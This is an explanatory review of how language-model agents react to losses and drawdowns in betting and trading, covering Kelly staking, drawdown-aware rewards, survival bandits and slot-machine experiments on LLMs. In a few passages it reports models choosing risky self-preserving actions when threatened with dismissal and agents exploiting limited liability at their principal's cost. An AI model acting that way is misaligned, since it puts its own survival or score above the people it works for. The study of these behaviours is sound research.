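# How Language-Model Agents Respond to Losses and Drawdowns in Sequential Decisions

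## Drawdowns and the ways an agent can respond to a loss

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. When other software carries out what the model writes, the combination is usually called an agent, and it can place bets, buy shares or manage a simulated shop. Language-model agents now make long series of such decisions, some with play money and some with real money, and in any long series they sometimes lose. After a loss, an agent may stop, change its approach, carry on as before, or take more risk to win the money back. The choice matters because a poor reaction to a modest loss can cost far more than the loss itself.

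### How a language model runs as an agent

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) starts from the fact that a model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the history of a game has to be included in the prompt, the text the model receives before each decision. In practice, a program in the harness writes this history. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its data, memory and tools and carries out its actions.

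*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of the loop. Its agents start with $100,000 and trade twenty large American stocks once a day over 82 trading days, using recorded 2025 prices. Each morning the harness lists every stock with its opening price, the agent's holding, the agent's actions over the past seven days and up to five recent news articles. The model picks stocks to examine further and receives more figures on them, such as the price-to-earnings ratio. It then chooses to increase, decrease or hold each position. The harness converts the chosen dollar amounts into shares and sends the decision back for revision if the account lacks the cash. The next day, the model receives the results as new text.

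The model learns of a loss by reading about it. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), the agent repeatedly chooses among decks with different rewards and penalties. After each choice, a message states the reward, the penalty and the points accumulated so far, and asks for the next choice. One version of the agent also receives a list of every earlier round. Another writes reflections on the last three rounds, with instructions to devise a new plan that "accounts for your mistake". A losing round may result from bad luck alone, so a model told to account for its mistake may well find one it didn't make and drop a sound strategy.

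Chen and colleagues do not list the account's highest past value among the agent's inputs, so an agent with only the listed inputs cannot work out how far the account has fallen from that peak.

The way an agent's history is presented changed behaviour a great deal in one experiment. Goodyear and colleagues had eighteen copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choose routes through a congested road network for forty rounds. One version of the network contained a shortcut that was never worse than the alternatives. When each agent received a full transcript of its own choices and payoffs, an average of about 8 of the 18 took the shortcut. When the agents received a summary of the same facts instead, the average was about 16. When they received the full transcript with their regret (how much better the best route would have done) in place of their payoffs, it was between 17 and 18. Agents with summaries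 also switched routes less. Goodyear and colleagues suspect that the full transcript made the agents short-sighted.

Memory may also affect an agent's risk and returns. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models for thirty days on simulated accounts at live market prices, each in otherwise matching configurations with and without persistent memory. With memory, all five had a smaller tail loss, a measure of how bad an account's worst stretches are. Returns were mixed. Grok-4.20 returned 2.9 percentage points more with memory than without it, while Qwen3-Max returned 6.5 points less. The trial covered only thirty days of one market, and GPT-5.4 stored just one memory, which it looked up repeatedly. Still, the lower risk is consistent with *TrustTrade* (2026), whose trading agent took substantially less risk and earned slightly less with memory and reflection than without them.

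The rest of the harness also affects how agents trade. In two months of live trading, *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that changing the model, among five that are now old, affected results less than changing the agent framework. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) found that agents shown a list of the top three rising assets chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth.

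Some changes of format have little effect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or betrays the other. Changing how the prompt recorded past rounds moved GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by at most 6.2 percentage points and produced no statistically significant change in three other models. Rewriting the description of GPT-5.2's character moved its rate by 75.2 points. Ten rounds make a short history, so the format may matter more in a longer one, but that would need to be tested. It is safest to apply a finding about how a model reacts to losses only to that model in the harness used to test it.

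### Drawdown and recovery

A drawdown is the fall in an account from its highest value so far, as a share of that value. If V is the account's value now and M is the highest value it has reached, then

drawdown = (M − V) ÷ M

Take an account that goes from 100 to 120 and then to 90. Its peak is 120, it has fallen by 30, and its drawdown is 30 ÷ 120, or 25%. Measured from the start, the same account is down only 10%. Had it stopped falling at 110, it would have been in profit and in a drawdown of about 8% at the same time. The maximum drawdown is the largest such fall in a whole run. (Some authors, Chen and colleagues among them, write it as a negative number.)

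The percentage gain needed to return to the peak is larger than the percentage lost, because the gain starts from a smaller base. An account that has fallen from 120 to 90 has to grow by 30 ÷ 90, or 33.3%, to reach 120 again. In general, recovering from a drawdown of d requires a gain of d ÷ (1 − d), so a 10% drawdown requires an 11.1% gain and a 50% drawdown requires a 100% gain.

### Halting, adapting, persisting and loss chasing

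An agent halts when it stops betting, trading or acting after losses, whether temporarily or permanently. It adapts when it continues with a changed stake, strategy or belief, and persists when it continues without changing anything. Loss chasing is continuing or raising the stakes after a loss in order to win the money back. Risk-reactive behaviour is a broader term for any change in how much risk an agent takes that results from its own earlier gains or losses.

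How these definitions apply depends on whether the stake is measured in dollars or as a share of the account. A bettor who always stakes 10% of the account is persisting, even though the stake in dollars shrinks with every loss. A bettor who begins with $100 and always stakes $10 seems just as steady, but after five losses the same $10 is 20% of the remaining $50, double the share at the start.

Loss chasing is also hard to identify from a list of stakes, because it depends on the agent's purpose, which the list doesn't show. An agent may raise its stake after a loss because it has learned something that improves its chances. To tell this apart from chasing, an observer needs to know what the agent had learned and how large a stake that knowledge justified.

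### The Kelly rule and five straight losses

In the simplest case, an even-money bet, the bettor wins or loses an amount equal to the stake, and there is a standard for how much to stake. Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, introduces it with a bettor who bets once a day for twenty days and has a two-thirds chance of winning each time. Staking everything every day maximises the average final fortune, at 315 times the starting money, but gives a 99.97% chance of ending with nothing. Ferguson calls this silly and instead considers how fast the money grows over a long run.

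If the bettor stakes a share f of the account each time and wins with probability p, the long-run growth rate per bet is

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the Kelly rule for an even-money bet:

f = 2p − 1

When p is one half or less, the right stake is zero.

Suppose an agent knows that its probability p of winning each even-money bet is 0.55, and it stakes 10% of its money each time. It starts with 100 and loses five times in a row, staking 10, then 9, then 8.10, and so on. It now has 59, a drawdown of 41%, and at the same stake it needs six straight wins to pass its old peak. It should still stake 10% of what it has, because nothing about the bet has changed. The chance of losing any five given bets is only 1.8%, but over 300 bets the agent should expect about three losing runs of five or longer. Stopping would give up a favourable game, and doubling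 the stake to recover faster would cut the growth rate to roughly zero.

Many people size their bets poorly even when they know the odds. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, and let them bet for half an hour on a simulated coin. They told the players that the coin came up heads 60% of the time, which makes the Kelly stake 20% of the balance, and capped winnings at $250. In simulations, a steady stake of between 10% and 20% reached the cap 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip, and quite a few thought it best to raise their bets after losing. Since the players knew the odds and the flips were independent, the right stake depended only on the balance, so raising bets after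 a loss was clearly a mistake.

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells the agent what p is. Ferguson proves that the same formula holds for a bettor who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth, if p stands for the chance of winning the next bet given everything observed so far. *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (Browne and Whitt, 1996) treats the same problem. Ferguson's theorem assumes that the bettor remembers all earlier results, which is not true of an agent whose harness shows only the last seven days.

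Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether p is 0.55 (the good case) or 0.45 (the bad case). Five straight losses have a probability of 1.8% in the good case and 5.0% in the bad one, so they multiply the odds of the good case by about 0.37. What the agent should do next depends on the odds it assigned to the good case before the losses.

| Chance of the good case at the start | First stake | Chance of the good case after five losses | Next stake |
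|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 95% | 9% | 87% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 2% | 35% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 27% | 0 |

An agent that starts with 95% confidence in the good case has good grounds to continue, with a slightly smaller stake. It should halt only when its losses outnumber its wins by fifteen. An agent that starts at 60% should halt after the third straight loss. For an agent that starts at 50%, five losses reduce the chance of the good case to 27%, and it should not be betting. It should not have begun, since the Kelly rule sets its first stake at zero. It could have had those five losses only if the game forced a minimum stake or the bets were for practice.

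So the right response to the same five losses can be to persist, adapt, halt or even raise the stake. In an example from Ferguson, a player bets on the colour of the next card from a shuffled deck with equal numbers of red and black cards. If a bettor backs red and the first five cards from an ordinary deck of 52 are black, the remaining cards favour red by 26 to 21, and the Kelly stake on red rises from zero to nearly 11%. The money already lost plays no part in this calculation, even though the bettor looks like someone chasing losses. A bettor who had only watched the five cards should stake the same share of their bankroll.

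All this assumes that the agent's probabilities are sound. An agent that overestimates its edge will stake too much, and *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) warns that this makes Kelly betting quite risky in practice. An agent that mistakes a 55% chance for a 60% chance will stake 20% of its money, which will not grow over the long run. *KellyBench* (2026), a season-long betting benchmark, notes that the professional bettor Bill Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount to allow for estimation errors. An owner may also dislike deep drawdowns for their own sake. Long (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes*, adds a constraint that serves as a proxy for a drawdown limit, and proves that at ordinary bookmakers' odds it changes how much the bettor stakes but not which outcomes they back. A cautious owner would therefore want the agent to stake less from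 the first bet onward, rather than become cautious only after the fifth.

### Why final profit is a poor judge

An observer can judge a response to a loss only by what the agent could have known when it responded, and final profit doesn't reflect that. Suppose five wins follow the five losses. An agent that kept betting 10% of its money ends with 95% of its starting amount, while one that stopped after the losses still has 59%. Judged by final profit, the agent that kept betting looks wiser, even if its true chance of winning each bet was 45% and it had good reason to stop.

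Agents with similar profits can also differ in their drawdowns and in how well they follow trading rules. In *STOCKBENCH*, two versions of the model Qwen3-235B finished with average returns of 2.4% and 2.5%, but their maximum drawdowns were 11.2% and 14.9%. Zhao and colleagues gave their agents trading rules, including a cap on leverage and a limit on how much of the account could sit in one asset. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.7% or 5.8% under these rules, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.88 for keeping the hard rules and GPT-5.4 scored 0.68.

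When an agent responds badly to a loss, there are three explanations to test. The first is reward design, which is the choice of what to score in training and when. A model that never earned anything by stopping may learn to keep betting. The second is myopic evaluation, which is judging a decision by its immediate result and ignoring its effect on later decisions. The fault can lie in the agent, the reward or the benchmark. The third is task understanding, which is whether the agent understands its goal, the rules and the period over which it has to achieve the goal.

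Different causes can produce the same response to a loss, so researchers have to examine the sequence of decisions to tell them apart. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) partly does this in a simulated produce business, where customers leave and supplies suffer shocks. It records separately whether an agent diagnosed the problem and whether it acted in time. An agent that never works out why customer orders have halved has probably misunderstood its situation. If an agent names the cause correctly but keeps buying as before, misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation.

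## Theory: how reward, time horizon and the risk of ruin shape the response

An agent that maximises its score perfectly can still respond badly to a loss if that score differs from what its owner wants. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The results are exact for such programs but less certain for a language model that is simply told to make money.

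### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Evaluation can be myopic in three ways. The agent may weigh each decision in isolation, the reward may score each step in isolation, or the benchmark may cover too short a period for later effects to appear.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give an example that involves reward, time horizon and the risk of ruin. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. A direct trip earns about 89 points on average, compared with 80 for a safe trip.

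Over many trips the order reverses, because a destroyed robot earns nothing more. The expected total from n direct trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ)

and the total from n safe trips is 80n. The direct route is ahead for up to 22 trips, and the safe route is ahead from 23 onward. Over 100 trips the safe route earns 8,000 points and the direct route about 5,650.

An agent that compares single trips takes the direct route. Even an agent that can plan will learn to do this if training credits each choice only with the points from that trip. A benchmark that stops after twenty trips will score agents that take the direct route above those that rightly avoid it.

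In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that short-sighted choices made a language-model agent perform worse. Their agent, built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. The researchers added traps, which were moves that scored well immediately but led away from the answer. When the agent always took the best-scoring next move, it often fell into a trap at the first step and rarely recovered. It fell into traps much less often when it simulated later moves before choosing. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the methods performed equally well, so the first choice accounted for most of the difference between them. However, the researchers imposed the rule of taking the best-scoring next move, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would be short-sighted without that rule. The task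 also involved no chance and no money.

### When looking further ahead does not help

Suppose an agent maximises its expected profit one step ahead, and it can make an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning. Each dollar staked earns ten cents on average, so the agent stakes everything each round. It survives ten rounds only if it wins all ten, which has a probability of about 0.25%.

An agent that plans all ten rounds to maximise its expected final money does the same thing, so this behaviour is not necessarily short-sighted. As with Ferguson's twenty-day bettor, the highest average final amount comes from a tiny chance of a very large fortune.

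Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, prove the same for a coin that adds 50% to the stake or takes away 40% of it, with equal chances. Staking everything maximises expected wealth over any number of rounds, while staking one quarter, the Kelly rule, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The researchers then trained some agents on profit and others on changes in log wealth, with each agent starting from 100 and playing 1,000 rounds. The median profit-trained agent ended with 0.00025, and the median agent trained on log wealth ended with 5,645. Training on profit still roughly achieved its aim of raising average profit. The profit-trained agent averaged about 48,000 over a million runs, because a few runs had enormous gains, while the agent trained on log wealth averaged about 15,900 over a hundred runs.

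The successful reward also scored each step separately. Changes in log wealth from each bet add up to the total change, so an agent that maximises expected log wealth only one bet ahead still stakes the correct 10% on the bet with a 55% chance of winning. An agent that bets everything may therefore have ignored the future, or it may have looked far ahead and maximised the wrong quantity. Telling it to plan would help only in the first case.

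A short benchmark can hide either fault. If the agent that stakes everything on the 55% bet is run a hundred times, about 17 runs should still have money after three rounds, and the average account across all hundred should be up by a third. After ten rounds, there is a 78% chance that all hundred have gone bust.

### Why drawdown is hard to score step by step

An account worth 90 has a drawdown of 10% if its peak was 100 and 25% if its peak was 120. If a reward depends only on the current balance and the latest action, it is the same in both cases for a given action. An agent that sees only its balance cannot distinguish the two cases.

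*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a broader result. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, its total cannot in general reproduce any of the standard risk-averse ways of valuing an outcome, including the logarithm, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already gained. The log-wealth reward avoids this limit because the trainer computes it from the running total, which reflects earlier gains and losses.

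*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows that any score that depends on the whole history can become a step-by-step reward, provided that the agent observes the necessary part of that history. For maximum drawdown, the necessary part is the current balance, the peak so far, and the deepest drawdown so far. The reward at each step is the negative of any increase in the deepest drawdown. If an account goes from 100 to 120, 90, 110 and 80, the agent loses 25 points at the fall to 90, nothing at 110, and another 8.3 points at 80. The total is 33.3, the maximum drawdown in percent.

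Under this score, a drawdown adds no penalty if it is shallower than an earlier one. At 110, for example, the agent can fall back to 90 without losing a point. A designer can instead penalise every further fall from the peak, as *PPO-HRAP* (2026) does in training a trading program. Using an exact score does not guarantee better behaviour on new data. Nägele and colleagues trained trading agents on the exact Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability, and compared them with agents trained on a common approximation. The exact score raised the ratio from 10.5 to 13.3 in the training years but made no significant difference in the test years.

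An owner may prefer to set a firm limit on drawdown. De Franco, Nicolle and Pham (2020), in *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information*, consider an investor who must always keep at least a fraction q of the highest wealth reached so far. If prices can fall by any amount between trades, the share of wealth in risky assets can be at most

1 − q × peak ÷ current wealth

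With a drawdown limit of 25%, q is 0.75. At a peak of 120, the investor may hold 25% of the account in risky assets. If the account falls to 100, the maximum is 10%, and at 90 it is zero. A rational agent may have to cut its risk sharply after a loss even if it has learned nothing new about the market, whereas a Kelly bettor with known odds would keep the same share at stake. An observer can't judge whether an agent is too timid without knowing which limit it is under. The agent also needs to know its peak to apply the limit, and the harness in *STOCKBENCH* did not list the peak.

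### The survival-bandit model

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions with uncertain payoffs. In a survival bandit, the agent also has a budget and must stop when the budget runs out. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) examined this setting earlier. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use it in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* to study agents that act for someone else, called the principal.

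Let b be the agent's budget and R the payoff of its action. The budget cannot fall below zero, so what the agent actually receives is

the larger of R and −b

The game ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the budget b reaches zero. The agent maximises the expected sum of what it receives. This goal has no explicit term for risk, but it creates two opposing incentives. The agent has a reason to ignore large losses, because it can lose no more than b, but also a reason to play safe, because ruin ends its income.

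Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove which incentive wins in three situations:

- With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff. A budget that covers the worst possible run of the remaining rounds is always sufficient, so the amount needed shrinks as the end approaches.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent takes the action most likely to keep it in the game, even at the cost of a lower average payoff. The more rounds remain, the smaller the gain in survival that justifies this.
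- With a small budget and few rounds left, it takes the action with the best upside and disregards how bad the downside is.

Their main example is an assistant that earns points for satisfying a user, who leaves if the points run out. Asking for more detail earns 1 point for certain. A moderate answer earns 10 points with a 90% chance and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. An extremely detailed answer earns 10 points with a 95% chance and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If the agent has 10 points and one round left, it can lose only 10, so the three actions earn it 1, 8 and 9 points on average. It therefore gives the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the principal. If it has the same 10 points but a very long conversation ahead, it keeps asking for more detail.

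Whether that caution is a fault depends on the principal. Someone whose whole fortune is in the agent's budget would also want the agent to avoid ruin. A firm that runs a thousand such agents and can replace any that fail would usually prefer the moderate answer.

### A limited-liability example

Suppose an agent has 10 left and its score cannot fall below zero. The agent can take a bet that wins 50 with probability 0.3 and loses 100 with probability 0.7. If it loses, its principal has to bear the remaining 90.

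| | Calculation | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| To the agent | 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10 | +8 |
| To the principal | 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 100 | −55 |

The agent takes the bet. If it had 30 left, it would decline, because the bet would be worth −6 to it. It accepts the bet when its balance is below about 21 and declines when its balance is higher. An agent that falls from 30 to 10 and then accepts this bet looks like a gambler trying to win the money back, but it would also accept if it had started with 10.

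Now suppose the game continues, and an agent still in play can expect a further profit of v, whatever its balance. Taking the bet is worth 8 + 0.3v, because the agent survives only if it wins. Declining is worth v. The agent declines if v exceeds about 11.4, so the same low balance can lead to recklessness near the end of a game and caution earlier on.

Punishing the bad outcome more heavily does not solve the problem. If the bet could lose 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would still lose only its last 10, and the bet would still be worth +8. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safe alternative instead, which works when that alternative cannot lead to any of the same outcomes as the risky action. In the last round of this example, a bonus of more than 8 for declining would be enough. However, an agent rewarded for declining bets may also decline good ones.

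They also suggest giving the agent a longer horizon, so that it has more to lose from ruin. In their calculations for the assistant, the agent stops choosing the risky answer when the horizon reaches between 100 and 200 rounds. A horizon that is too long may make the agent overcautious.

A penalty can work if the budget doesn't cap it. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) adds a separate penalty for ruin, and its agents survive more often as that penalty rises. In this example, any ruin penalty above 11.4 would make the agent decline the bet. If the designer controls the scoring, the most direct solution is to let the score go below zero, which makes the bet worth −55 to the agent as well.

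### Why a prompted language model may not fit

All these results assume an agent that knows its reward and the odds, and finds the best course of action. A prompted language model instead works from a description of a goal. It was trained on other objectives, such as predicting text or completing tasks, and may never have been rewarded for the game it is playing.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five models, all now old, on a small version of their problem. The player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. A silver coin always pays $1, while a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances. The game stops if the player runs out of money. With three rounds to play and losses capped at the player's balance, starting with gold gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver gives the higher expected balance.

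All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold when told to compute as much as they needed, and silver when told to limit their reasoning. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical result, but it suggests that better reasoning can make a model more willing to exploit limited liability.

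The models' written answers show how hard such choices are to interpret. The prompt's instruction to "pay up" after losing on gold could mean that the debt counts, and GPT-4o wrote that a loss would take the balance to −$9. Silver is the right choice under that reading, so GPT-4o's answer may reflect a different understanding of the rules rather than a failure to plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in the ten-round game, but its calculation ignored the cap on losses that it had used in the three-round game, so a correct choice is weak evidence that a model has optimised.

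Models also differ in their attitudes to losses. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated how heavily models weigh a loss against a gain of the same size, where 1 means they weigh both equally. The estimates ranged from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.585 for Llama 4 Maverick, all far below the human benchmark.

A prompt alone can also make a model act as if its survival were at stake. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), models managed a company's financial files after being warned that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. Most of the models tested turned to risky ways of preserving themselves, at least in their private reasoning. Under the survival-bandit model, the reason would be the value of the income lost through dismissal, but the prompt may instead have led the models to imitate people who fear for their jobs.

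### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations have different remedies, so changing one thing at a time can help tell them apart. The table has a separate row for each of the three kinds of myopic evaluation.

| Explanation | What should make a difference | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward design | Retraining the model on a different score | Models trained on very different scores respond to losses in the same way |
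| Myopic agent | Making the agent compare whole sequences before it acts | It errs just as often when the best immediate choice is also the best later on |
| Myopic reward | Retraining with later results credited to earlier choices | The behaviour survives that retraining |
| Myopic benchmark | Running the same agents for longer, which should change their ranking | The ranking stays the same in long runs |
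| Poor task understanding | Spelling out the goal, the rules, the odds and the period | The agent states all of these correctly and still chooses badly |

These causes can overlap. If training rewards each step separately, the agent may learn to consider only one step at a time. An instruction to plan ahead might then help, even though the problem began in training.

Testing for loss chasing requires a further comparison, between an agent that starts with $60 and one that has fallen from $100 to $60. Both are told the same odds and have the same number of rounds left. If each cares only about its future wealth, they should stake the same amount, however short-sighted they are. Under a drawdown limit, the agent that lost money should stake less. If it stakes more, neither short-sightedness nor limited liability can explain the difference, because the effects of both depend on the current balance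 and not on how the agent reached it.

An agent might chase losses because it misunderstands the task, for instance by believing that a win is due after several losses. A reward for finishing at or above the starting balance could also explain the behaviour. With one even-money bet left, an agent that fell from $100 to $60 can meet that target only by staking at least $40, while an agent that started with $60 can meet it by not betting. The model may also have learned loss chasing from human writing about gambling. In that case, the behaviour should depend on whether the prompt describes a casino or an abstract choice with the same payoffs.

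## Gambling experiments in which the model may stop

When every bet loses money on average, an agent should stop betting, however much it has already lost. A slot machine is therefore a simple test of whether a model can stop. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, ran this test on six models over 19,200 games. They first posted the study in September 2025, and the newest version, from 2026, adds many control experiments.

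### Six models at a losing slot machine

Each game began with $100. The machine paid three times the stake with a 30% chance and nothing otherwise, so the average profit on each dollar staked was

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10

A player therefore loses ten cents of every dollar staked, on average. Each spin is independent of the last, and the Kelly stake is zero at any balance. The best choice is to leave without playing, and leaving is still the best choice after a loss.

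The researchers fixed the stake at $10 in half the games and let the model choose a stake of $5 or more each round in the other half. The basic prompt contained the setting (a slot machine at a casino), the starting money, the current balance, the results so far, and a choice between betting and stopping. The researchers then added five elements in every combination: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise the reward, a hint that a hidden pattern might exist, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. That made 32 prompts, and each model played 50 games with each prompt under each betting rule.

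| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stake | Bankrupt, own stake | Average rounds, own stake | Average loss, own stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | $60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | $17 |

None of the models consistently declined to play. Even when the stake was fixed, they placed at least one bet in 62% to 99% of games, but they usually stopped after a few rounds and lost $10 or less on average.

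The near-zero bankruptcy rates at the fixed stake are weak evidence of good judgement. Losing $100 at $10 a round takes at least ten rounds, and the average fixed-stake game was shorter than that for every model. Lee and colleagues therefore ran further games in which the fixed stake equalled the most the model could choose. They tested three of the commercial models at four limits from $10 to $70, with all five additions in the prompt. The models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own stakes in all twelve comparisons, although two of the differences at the $10 limit could be due to chance. At the $70 limit, GPT-4.1 mini went bankrupt in 2% of games with the fixed stake and in 56% when it chose its own, even though its average stake was only $26.

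Short-sightedness is a poor explanation for these results. A model that maximized expected profit on the next bet alone would stop, because that bet loses money on average. Limited liability doesn't explain them either, since the model can't stake more than it has and so bears every loss in full. The experiment can't test reward design as an explanation, because nobody retrained the commercial or open models on a different score. These games can, however, directly test whether poor task understanding is the cause.

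### Four betting rules on one model

Lee and colleagues ran four versions of the game on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to find out which freedom to choose caused the harm. Each version let the model decide one more thing than the version before.

| Betting rule | Games with a bet | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers set the stake at $70 | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 | 2% |
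| Model names its stake once, up to $70 | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 | 5% |
| Model may change its stake each round, up to $70 | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 | 85% |
| Model may change its stake each round, up to $100 | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 | 80% |

When each bet is fixed at $70, two straight losses end the game because the second bet takes whatever money remains. The model still rarely went bankrupt. It declined to play in 39% of games, and when it did play, it usually quit after a loss.

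When the model could choose its stake only once, its average stake fell by roughly half and it became somewhat more willing to keep playing, but its bankruptcy rate rose only to 5%. When it could revise its stake each round, it bet again after its first loss in every game that had one, and it went bankrupt in 85% of games, although its average stake was smaller. Raising the limit to $100 had no further effect.

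Lee and colleagues conclude that betting again after a loss is a bigger cause of bankruptcy than large stakes are. The total amounts staked support this conclusion. Multiplying the average stake by the average number of rounds gives about $70 per game when the model sets its stake once and about $490 when it can change it. The expected loss is 10% of the amount staked, so it rises from about $7 to about $49.

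Continuing to play is enough to cause most of these bankruptcies, even if the stake never rises. On this machine, a player who bets one third of the starting money every round will go bankrupt within 15 rounds about 69% of the time. The four versions therefore show that the model failed to stop, but not whether it was trying to win its money back.

They also do not explain why the freedom to revise made such a difference. One possibility is that a model with a fixed stake can respond to a loss only by stopping, while a model that can change its stake can also bet less. Betting less looks prudent but only slows the losses. In one game, for example, GPT-4.1 mini's reasoning was that $5 bets would recover its losses gradually without much risk.

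The conclusion also fits some of the Gemini 2.5 Flash results. In the games with a $70 limit and all five additions, Gemini played every game under both rules. With the stake fixed at $70, it lasted 2.9 rounds and went bankrupt 20% of the time. When it chose its own stakes, which averaged $48, it lasted 5.9 rounds and went bankrupt 62% of the time. In the main experiment, however, about two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies with its own stakes came from a single large first bet. Gemini had no earlier loss to react to in those games, so it went bankrupt only because of the size of its stake.

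### How much of it was loss chasing

Individual games can look like loss chasing. dpa-AFX's *Are Large Language Models Prone To Gambling Addictions?* describes a game in which GPT-4.1 mini lost $10 in the first round and then proposed betting its remaining $90 to win back the loss.

Lee and colleagues found that, on average, the four commercial models raised their bets after 7% to 10% of losing streaks and 14.5% to 22% of winning streaks. The models were also slightly more likely to quit after losing than after winning. After a loss, they usually kept playing without betting more dollars.

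The newest version of the study gives more weight to the stake as a share of the balance, which did rise after losses. This measure can make persistence look like chasing, because a constant dollar stake becomes a larger share of the balance as the balance shrinks.

The models' written reasoning offers some evidence that they bet to recover losses. Lee and colleagues searched it for phrases such as "win back" and "recoup". In five of the six models, the share of decisions after a loss that contained such phrases was 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points higher when the model chose its own stake than when it did not. Telling the models to set a target raised the count per game in all six, though longer games also leave more room for such phrases.

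Counting keywords doesn't show whether the model endorses the idea it mentions. In one response that Lee and colleagues list as an example of loss recovery, GPT-4.1 mini wrote that it "might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", but then warned that doing so could use up its funds. The word "recover" counts as loss chasing there, although the model was warning against it. The researchers acknowledge that no human has validated their keyword rules.

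Because every slot-machine game began at $100, the study also lacks the most helpful comparison, between an agent that starts with $60 and one that has fallen to $60.

### When stopping looks like failure

The basic prompt gives the model no objective. It opens with "You are playing a slot machine game at a casino", so a model trained to carry out tasks may reasonably assume that its task is to play. In the games with matched limits, two of the three commercial models never went bankrupt under this prompt, whatever the betting rule, but both often did when the prompt included all five additions.

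Lee and colleagues report bankruptcy rates with and without the additions for four models. With free stakes, the rate rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59% with all five. The instructions to set a target and to maximise the reward had the strongest effects. In a separate check, Gemma 2 9B chose to stop in 64% of decisions without the target instruction and in 6% with it.

A target changes which choice is right. If the model has $100 and sets a target of $300, stopping gives it no chance of reaching the target, while betting everything gives it a 30% chance. A model trying to reach the target should therefore gamble, and if it goes bankrupt, that is partly because it followed instructions.

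Lee and colleagues tested targets more closely in a second game, framed as an investment. Each round offered three risky options and a safe exit that ended the game. All the risky options lost 10% on average and differed only in how widely their results varied. Telling the model to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate from 16% to 50% in GPT-4o mini and from 6% to 33% in GPT-4.1 mini. The increase averaged 24.5 percentage points across the four commercial models, while the rate barely changed in the two open models.

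The commercial models also raised their own targets during play in roughly a third of the games with a target instruction. Such revisions were more common with that instruction than without it. Following instructions is a weaker explanation for raising a target, at least when the model has already reached its first one, because it could have stopped with that target met.

The same investment game casts doubt on the idea that a model has a fixed tendency to gamble. When Llama 3.1 8B chose its own stakes, it went bankrupt in 72% of slot-machine games but took the safe exit in about 90% of investment games (723 of 800). The average loss is 10% in both games. However, the investment prompt gave the odds of every option, listed getting the money back as a choice, set a lower limit on stakes and did not mention a casino. Any of these differences could have helped the model stop.

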